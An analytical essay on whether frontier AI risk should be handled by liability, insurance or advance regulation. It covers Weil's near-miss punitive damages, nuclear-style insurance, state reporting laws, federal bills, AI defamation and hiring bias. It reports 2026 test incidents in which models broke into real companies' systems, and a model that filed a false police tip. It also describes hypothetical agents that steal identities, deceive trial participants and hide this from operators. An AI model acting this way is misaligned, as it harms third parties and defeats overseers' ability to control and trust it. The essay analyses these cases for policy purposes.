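Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy while facing lawsuits over a small number of deaths. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, could contribute to far greater harm, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon or shutting down a city's power grid. In Shavell's model, harm on that scale is a reason to regulate, because no company could pay for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House nevertheless wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. The law professor Gabriel Weil also thinks liability could be the main way to keep AI safe, but only if the law changes first.

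### Why ordinary lawsuits would fail

The main objection is that a large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than even the richest developer could pay for. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because an enormous bill seems unfair. A bad enough catastrophe might leave no working courts, and Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction.

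Developers may also escape liability when a malicious user causes the harm. Courts often treat a criminal's misuse of a product as an intervening cause, which frees the manufacturer from liability if it could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse of their own models, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable crimes, and each American state could decide the matter differently for AI. Weil also expects that a developer that ran all the standard safety tests would usually escape negligence liability if someone got around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

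An AI agent can cause harm even when its user isn't malicious. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines someone who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides what it has done, so the user neither intended the crime nor could have detected it. Under current Rhode Island law, a victim would have to show that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no such precaution. Weil defends a Rhode Island bill he helped design, which would close this gap. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

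Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about overconfident companies. Suppose ten developers each estimate the danger of releasing a similar model, and their estimates are right on average. The developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release its model, and it has probably underestimated the danger. Liability doesn't correct this mistake, because a company responds only to the damages it expects to pay. They conclude that tort law is a useful complement to regulation but can't replace it.

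### Weil's proposal: damages for near misses

Weil accepts that compensation can't deter a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes charging developers for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from the humans in charge. The harm is limited, but the developer has released a system that deceives its operators, and the developer could not have been confident that the deception would stop at one trial.

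Weil (2024) puts numbers on the example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, or 200 times their compensation.

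This calculation makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if the release was certain to lead to a lawsuit like this one. If there was only a one in ten chance of that, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil's general formula, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can correct for this. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

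S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected. If the developer should have expected a one in ten chance of causing $10 million of compensable harm, C_T is $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 in compensation is a tenth of C_T, so each receives $200 million, and the developer pays $20 billion in total. Weil also suggests that courts could measure C_T by the harm the system actually did, which would be easier but would bring back the underpayment.

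The last part of the formula measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average across all the compensable harm. Someone whom the system deceived might receive five times as much, for the same injury, as someone harmed by a dose the system miscalculated. This is sensible, since a developer can fix arithmetic errors without making its system less deceptive.

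This would be difficult under American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and plaintiffs could rarely prove either against an AI developer. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. Constitutional limits are harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Nine times the compensation in the clinical trial would be $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion risk. One precedent, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), helps Weil. The Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But the attorneys general who attacked the Florida verdict against Tesla were objecting to punitive damages of less than five times the compensation.

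### Are there enough near misses?

The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a company can pay at most $20 billion for any one near miss. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, its payments could total $20 trillion per catastrophe. If there are only ten, they could total $200 billion, which is far too little to deter a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. Covering that cost would take at least 50 near misses. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as the FDA approves drugs.

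Commercial insurers would cover at most roughly $20 billion for one company, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 study by Cristian Trout. Some developers could pay more from their own funds. Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion judgment, but that it would probably bankrupt smaller developers and might bankrupt OpenAI. OpenAI has since grown a great deal, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But it was still making large losses, so its ability to pay would depend on investors.

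Incidents disclosed in 2026 give some evidence about how often near misses happen. Between July and September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

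These incidents partly support Weil. Three developers had near misses within a few months, and in each case a model did something unintended that could have gone worse. Nobody can calculate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, because no catastrophe has happened, but near misses are evidently not very rare.

It is less clear that such incidents would lead to punitive damages. Somebody has to sue, and a company whose systems a model has entered may have lost little beyond what it spent investigating and repairing them. The developer may also be slow to notice. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

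The public also knows about most of these incidents because the developers disclosed them. If every disclosure could lead to damages of $2 billion, developers would have a strong reason to keep quiet about incidents or not investigate them. Weil's proposal therefore seems to need a legal duty to report incidents, which is a form of advance regulation.

Developers could also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil concedes this and relies on the last part of his formula to limit it, but the formula only applies if there is a lawsuit. Weil describes the most dangerous case as a system that serves its users faithfully until it gets the chance to do something much more ambitious. Such a system would produce no near misses to sue over. The models in the 2026 incidents made no known attempt to hide, so those incidents are weak evidence of how often a model that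 did hide would be detected.

### When experts disagree

Weil also argues that liability adjusts to the harm AI causes, so legislatures don't have to decide which experts are right. Some researchers think advanced AI could soon kill everyone, and others think this is fantasy. A legislature that writes safety rules has to choose between them, or settle on a compromise that may be wrong in either case. Under liability, developers will pay little if the sceptics are right and AI injures few people, and a lot if the pessimists are right. Developers that expect to pay a lot will be careful from the start.

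The argument is convincing for ordinary injuries, such as identity theft by an AI agent. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because under Weil's proposal the damages depend mainly on an estimate of what might have happened. The experts' disagreement would then arise again in court. If one expert witness puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in 500 and another at one in 50,000, the jury must choose between damages of $2 billion and $20 million. Developers can't predict which it will choose, and such wide uncertainty may lead them to take too little care, as Kolstad and colleagues found for negligence.

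Weil suggests that technical tests could narrow the range. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that it could, and then the chance that it would if it could. If the first is 10% and the second is 2%, the combined chance is 0.2%, the figure in the clinical trial example. Adding up the expected harm from every route testers examined gives a minimum estimate of N, since they will have missed some. Testers can measure capabilities fairly directly, but the second probability is much harder to estimate, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

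Weil also replies that regulators have to make the same estimates, if only implicitly, and that juries make them later, with more information from how the system failed. The first point is fair, but the second fits badly with his own method, which defines N as the risk a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer released the system. He says the probabilities should not change because an accident later happened. The accident can show experts which dangers to examine, but a jury that follows his instructions can't use it as evidence that the danger was greater. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived sick people may find it hard to follow those instructions.

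### Insurers as regulators

An insurer has to estimate the risk before an accident and loses money if its estimate is too low. It can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance also makes a company less careful, since somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asks when insurers' controls reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

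He finds that insurers are best at reducing harm from severe accidents that hurt people other than the insured company's customers. In studies of environmental insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. Insurers also make more effort when they have a few large policies instead of thousands of small ones, and when they specialise in one industry. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have a particularly good record.

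Competition can discourage insurers from paying for safety research, because rivals can use the results and undercut the prices of the insurer that funded it. A monopoly insurer avoids that problem but may create another under negligence law. Courts judge a company's care partly by what the rest of its industry does, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could save money by keeping everyone's standards low. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays for accidents whatever the standard is.

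Insurers are much worse at handling dangers they haven't thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. After the September 11 attacks, affordable terrorism insurance largely disappeared until the US government stepped in. Trout reasonably concludes that making insurers consider a danger at all can matter more than giving them an accurate model of it.

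The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, since insurers have found this hard in cybersecurity. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on the size of a company's operations, would discourage developers from expanding too fast. Insurers can also require particular precautions, and many already refuse cyber insurance to companies with weak login security.

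Insurers now mostly avoid catastrophic AI risk. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI itself. In late 2025 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Each exclusion also removes a potential regulator, because an insurer that will not have to pay for a disaster has no reason to inspect policyholders to prevent it.

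Trout therefore recommends that the law require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. They could not buy it from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do little to restrain the parent. Insurers told him that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount covered, but the market would probably fail above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government could make insurers share the risk.

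At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. OpenAI could afford that, but $2 billion is only 0.2% of the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example, so the premium would reflect very little of the worst-case risk. This insurance would be useful mainly for the inspections and conditions that come with it. Requiring it would also be advance regulation. Weil, who supports compulsory insurance too, admits that his version is "a bit of a hybrid", because a developer that can't find an insurer or enough capital of its own can't release its system.

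### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model for this is nuclear power. In the 1950s, American electricity companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, directed claims towards them and capped their total liability.

Today each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every commercial reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. Nuclear companies have a good reason to watch one another, since they all pay for one company's accident. The specialist insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs engineers who inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find.

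No accident in the United States has come close to the limit. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, roughly ten times the American limit.

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for "critical AI occurrences". The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a limit. With one company responsible, insurers don't have to cover the same accident under several policies, so they can offer more cover. Trout argues that a limit weakens deterrence only slightly, because a company can't pay more than it has anyway.

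Weil rejects this model. A limit on liability passes the cost of the worst accidents to the public, which he thinks is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear as much of the risk as possible. Each position is right about a different kind of company. A $16 billion limit would not weaken the incentives of a start-up worth $5 billion, which could not pay more than that anyway, but it would spare Alphabet large damages that it could otherwise have to pay.

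Both proposals go beyond what the nuclear example can support. American reactors have needed a federal licence for as long as the Price-Anderson Act has been in force, and both federal inspectors and the insurers' engineers visit them. The nuclear record is good evidence that insurance can add something to regulation, but it can't show what would happen with only insurance and liability.

### Reporting duties in three states

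Three states require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but not to get approval for a model. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it protects employees who report dangers.

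New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

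These laws fix some weaknesses of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under negligence law, a developer may avoid studying a danger because its own report could later help a plaintiff. A duty to assess and report removes that choice. A published framework also gives courts something definite to compare with what the developer did. Legislators don't need to know which safeguards work to pass these laws.

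However, they leave developers a lot of freedom. A company largely decides what its framework promises, and a $1 million fine is trivial for a business with billions in revenue. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion into another company's computers that injures nobody and involves no such deception appears to fall outside the definition, although a regulator would most want to hear about this kind of near miss.

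### Federal proposals

Congress has considered making the states' approach national. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to follow published plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A Senate draft in September went further and would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

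By early December, Congress had passed none of the three main regulatory proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Other bills would change who can sue or go to prison.

| Proposal | What it would add |
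|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations and blocking powers, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents |
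| CLAIM Act (draft) | Easier lawsuits by third parties against developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer liability for defective design and failure to warn |

The 2026 intrusions influenced this debate. A press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies as a reason for the SAFE AI Act. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing at which Senator Josh Hawley called for new AI regulation, against the wishes of the White House and much of his own party. The near misses have therefore had some of the effect Weil wanted, but by prompting legislation instead of damages.

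The liability bills would settle some of the uncertainty about who pays. Stanciuc reports that experts doubt whether existing American law covers rogue agents, which is a problem for a White House that wants to rely on lawsuits. The draft CLAIM Act addresses this directly by making it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a broader product liability law, but neither bill would give a company the money to pay for a catastrophe.

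Criminal liability could reach further than civil liability, because the threat of prison doesn't depend on a company's assets. The bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At the September hearing, senators from both parties argued that such liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). But serious crimes usually require proof of intent or recklessness, and in many of these cases the developer made an honest mistake. Harsh penalties for such mistakes would also discourage disclosure even more than large damages would.

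### The case against early rules

Opponents of early regulation argue that nobody yet knows which safeguards work. Weil quotes a 2024 letter in which Anthropic made this point about SB 1047, an earlier California bill. The company described AI safety as a young field in which best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research", and preferred to deter catastrophes by holding companies responsible for them. Weil agrees that regulators are badly placed to write detailed technical rules. A rule can make every developer adopt a known precaution, but it doesn't give them a reason to look for a better one.

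Legal thresholds can also go out of date. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

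The other worry is that regulation protects large companies from competition. An annual audit that cost $5 million would take 1% of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. Compulsory insurance would be much worse, since a $200 million premium would take 40% of the smaller developer's revenue. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported a federal moratorium partly because he thought differing state liability rules would also disadvantage smaller developers. Weil replies that strict liability involves no compliance work that could vary between states.

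These are good arguments against detailed safety standards and against expensive duties for small companies. They are weaker against the state laws, which let each developer choose its safeguards and place their main duties on large companies. A small developer could still build a dangerous model, so exempting small developers to protect competition also carries a risk.

Large developers have not always asked for strict rules to keep out rivals. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according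 to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The objections apply most strongly to prior approval, which the MONITOR Act would require. Weil blames strict regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear power in the United States, although nuclear power is far safer than coal. An AI regulator that refused every model whose safety it could not establish might block most of them, along with any medicines or scientific discoveries they would have helped produce. If it approved them anyway, it would have little evidence for its decisions, because it would lack the same tests that Weil's juries lack.

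## Criteria drawn from the cases and applied to AI risks

It is unusually hard to decide whether to address catastrophe from a frontier model through advance regulation or after-the-fact remedies, because neither regulators nor juries have good tests for it. The decision is easier for most AI risks, and the cases in which governments chose not to regulate in advance suggest criteria for making it.

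### Comparing the cases

The table compares seven harms. Engineered crops appear twice, because lawsuits dealt well with contaminated grain and badly with an escaped grass. The table omits the EU's lowest tier, which contains too many unrelated uses to score together, and the American moratorium, which never took effect. The scores are judgements, and others could reasonably score several of the harms differently.

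| | Contaminated crops | Escaped grass | Posts on platforms | Credit default swaps | Sepsis software | Companion chatbots | Frontier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Mostly | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Bounded | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Independent across victims | No | No | Mostly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
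| Traceable to a cause | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Payable by the party responsible | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Open to suit | Yes | No | Mostly no | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Firms know more than regulators | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision easy to undo | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did after-the-fact remedies cope? | Yes | No | No | No | Unknown | Partly | Untested |

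Lawsuits clearly worked only for contaminated crops, which were also the only harm that victims could see, trace to its source, sue over and collect damages for. Every other harm failed at least one of these conditions, though not always the same one. For years hardly anyone could sue Meta over users' posts, even though it had the money to pay damages. AIG's counterparties had the right to sue, but the company could not pay them. A patient could sue over a faulty sepsis alarm but would probably never learn that it had failed. Nobody owned the wild grass, so there was no owner who could sue over damage to it.

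Whether victims' losses are independent doesn't distinguish the cases where liability worked from those where it failed. About 11,000 rice farmers lost money at the same time, and Bayer still paid because it could afford the total. Simultaneous losses defeat liability when they add up to more than the company has. Shavell counts a company's superior knowledge in favour of liability, but that doesn't distinguish the cases either. The platforms knew more than any regulator, yet this did little for their victims, because a company has little reason to use its knowledge to protect others unless it expects to pay for the harm.

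Whether a harm can be reversed separates the cases about as well as the strength of the remedy does, and seven harms are too few to show which matters more. In theory, irreversibility matters most when the remedy also fails.

The difficulty of undoing a government's decision had little effect on whether harm occurred, but mistakes lasted much longer when the decision was hard to undo. Section 230 and the exclusion of swaps were both statutes. Congress took 22 years to make its first substantial cut to Section 230 and almost ten years to reverse the swaps exclusion. No statute protected companion chatbots, and states had specific rules for them in force within 20 months of the death that led to the first major lawsuit.

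### An ordered test

A government can turn these findings into three questions, which it should take in order:

1. Could the harm be so large that no company or insurer could pay for it, or could it spread irreversibly before anyone could stop it? If so, some advance duty is justified even if the harm is unlikely.
2. If not, does the remedy work in practice? Victims must be able to notice the harm, trace it, bring a claim and collect the money. If they can't do one of these things, the government should try to repair the remedy.
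3. If a serious gap remains, would an advance rule prevent enough of the remaining harm to justify its cost? If it wouldn't, the government should leave the risk alone, even though some victims will go without compensation.

A single death is irreversible, but a government that regulated in advance every activity that might kill someone would have to license even the use of ladders. An isolated death therefore belongs under the question about remedies. It also matters in the comparison of costs, where a cheap precaution against a child's death is easy to justify, as it was for companion chatbots in 2023. Even for a possible catastrophe, a duty to report incidents or submit to audits, rather than a licence, may be the most that anyone can usefully require while safety tests are poor.

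The order matters because the value of a rule depends on how well liability already works. Suppose an activity would cause $100 million of harm a year without any law. Liability would prevent $80 million of it, and a rule costing $30 million would prevent $90 million. The rule has a net benefit of $60 million compared with no law, but if liability already works, it prevents only another $10 million of harm and so loses $20 million. An official who skips the question about remedies would compare the rule with no law and impose it despite that loss.

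Officials have to consider whether a risk could be catastrophic before they compare costs, because that comparison requires a probability. Companies can usually say what a rule would cost them, while expert estimates of the probability of a catastrophe may differ by a factor of 100. If officials start with costs, they tend to give more weight to the companies' figure because it is more certain.

A weighted score would also mislead, because it averages the conditions for compensation when a victim needs all of them to be met. Suppose the victims of one harm have a 90% chance of noticing it, a 90% chance of tracing it and only a 5% chance of getting past an immunity rule, and the company can pay 90% of what it owes. These figures average 69%, but the company can expect to pay for less than 4% of the harm it does. A second harm that scores 60% on all four has a lower average, yet its victims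 would recover about 13% of their losses, more than three times the share for the first harm.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* sorts risks in a similar way, by their complexity and the time available to respond, a scheme it takes from the political scientist Louis Pauly. Private insurance works best for simple risks with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and insurers are already piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors. The paper adds that the defendant may be abroad, a problem that is easy to miss when most of the cases are American. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but it was unclear which country's courts and laws would apply, and the claim never went ahead.

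### False statements in AI search answers

German courts have since dealt with a similar complaint against Google. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the online shop of a Munich publisher together with the German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview, the AI-generated summary above the search results, answered yes and described the business as "known for dubious business practices". Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies. None of the linked pages connected those companies with the publisher, and the page cited first did not mention the publisher.

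The publisher and its subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. They used the form, but a similar text still appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. On 28 May the court banned Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

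Under German law, an ordinary search engine has to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without search engines and they can't investigate every page they list. Munich Regional Court I held that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can search without them and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement. It added that the publishers accused in the summary would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites had never made the accusation.

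Google argued that users can check the links and know AI can be wrong. The court replied that a newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article underneath corrects it, and that a summary would be of little use if people had to check every link. The court's reasoning is convincing, particularly for an answer that begins with "yes".

The law is unsettled. The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the Munich view and notes that one related case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court treated AI search answers as summaries of other people's information. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not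 reputation, so both rulings could stand.

American victims face more obstacles. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, consider why Section 230 offers no protection for text that an AI generates, but getting past Section 230 is only the start:

- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, lost customers after Google's AI said the state had sued it over deceptive sales. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that no such lawsuit existed and that Google's correction tools didn't help. The company sued in March 2025 and wants more than $100 million. The following January the two sides were still at the stage of settling which court should hear the case, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.
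- Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes, so it may never produce a public precedent.
- The activist Robby Starbuck says a Google chatbot invented sexual assault accusations against him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his case proceed without deciding whether Google was liable (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

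Under the ordered test, defamation in AI answers is a risk to leave to the courts. The harm is serious for the victim but bounded, Google is easy to identify, and it can pay. The Munich publishers got an injunction less than four months after they complained. An advance duty to verify every answer would be very expensive, even though most answers defame nobody.

The remedy still needs fixing, because a victim may not know what answers other people are getting from the AI, and an answer can change before anyone records it. A law could require search companies to keep copies of their AI answers for a few months and to respond to complaints within a fixed time, neither of which would require a regulator to judge what is true.

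The harder dispute is whether a company should owe damages for a false answer before anyone has complained. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) warns that some AI services might leave countries that follow the Munich court, because no company can make every answer correct. Fraudsters would also complain about accurate warnings, and a company worried about liability might remove them. A reasonable compromise would let victims stop a false statement without proving fault, but award damages only if the company had been careless or had ignored a complaint. Under that rule, Wolf River would still have a good claim for the customers it lost after it tried Google's tools.

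### Purchasing errors by AI agents

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to buy one printer cartridge and it buys ten. The user will see the charge, will know which company supplied the agent, and may be able to return the extra cartridges. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, though not a hotel booking for particular dates. Even if a faulty update cost a million users $40 each, a large developer could pay the $40 million total.

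The weak point is that hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $40. Bank refunds might not help either. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent the card had authorised whatever it bought. Legislators could fix this by requiring the agent's provider to refund purchases that clearly departed from the user's instructions. Cheap tribunals would also help. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 because the chatbot had misinformed him about refunds.

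Techdirt quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects liability to make many uses of AI agents unprofitable. He is probably right about some AI lawyers and doctors, whose mistakes can be very expensive. The provider of a shopping agent can limit its liability cheaply by having the agent ask for confirmation before it spends more than a set amount. Agents that trade shares pose a different problem, because many of them could sell at once and harm people who never used one.

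### Biased hiring tools

Discrimination law already gives rejected applicants a remedy, but they have great difficulty telling whether bias harmed them. Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones. Out of 100 older applicants, it rejects 80, of whom ten would have passed at the younger group's rate. Each rejected older applicant therefore has a one in eight chance of having been rejected because of the bias, and the rejection letter contains no sign of it.

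Crude discrimination is easier to catch. Hilbert cites a 2020 system that automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. One applicant exposed it by reapplying with a later date of birth, and the company, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023. Reapplying with a changed detail would rarely reveal a small statistical bias.

Suing the software supplier could help, because one supplier may screen applicants for thousands of employers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge accepted that a supplier could be liable as the employers' agent and allowed the claim to proceed. The judge did not find the supplier liable, although Hilbert describes it as having been held liable.

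This risk therefore passes the screen for catastrophe but fails the check on remedies. The obvious fix is to require employers or suppliers to record each group's pass rate and disclose the figures to a court or regulator. That is a light form of advance regulation, and it should be fairly cheap because the companies hold most of the data. Prior approval would add much less, because a tool that is fair for one employer's applicants may be unfair for another's.

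A duty to keep records should apply whether or not an employer thinks its software made the hiring decision. New York City has required annual bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tool, so the researchers couldn't tell which ones were breaking it.

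### Voice-cloning fraud

A fraudster can copy a person's voice from a short recording, call that person's parents and ask for money urgently. The parents could sue, but they rarely know who the fraudster was, and the money has usually gone abroad. They also rarely know which voice-cloning tool the fraudster used, so making its developer liable would help only occasionally.

In bank-transfer fraud, the bank that sent the money is easy to find and able to pay. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment companies to reimburse most victims who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies split the cost, which gives both a reason to delay suspicious payments and close fraudsters' accounts. The rule applies whether or not the fraudster used AI. Critics can fairly object that honest customers pay for it through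 higher charges, and that people may become less careful if they expect a refund. But few people take less care with their savings because they might be refunded after an investigation.

A simple advance rule could also help. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying someone's voice without consent. A rule could require companies to have the speaker read out a random sentence, which would take a few seconds. Criminals could switch to freely available software, so the rule would mostly stop those unwilling to make that effort. Repairing the remedy through the banks seems more valuable than regulating the tool, though there is no strong reason not to do both.

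### AI-assisted cyberattacks and the case for resilience

Cyberattacks range from a defaced website to a regional power cut, so they don't all belong in one group. The people behind small attacks are usually as hard to sue as phone fraudsters. The worst attacks fail the screen for catastrophe because many organisations run the same software, and an AI system that finds one flaw in it could help an attacker strike all of them at once.

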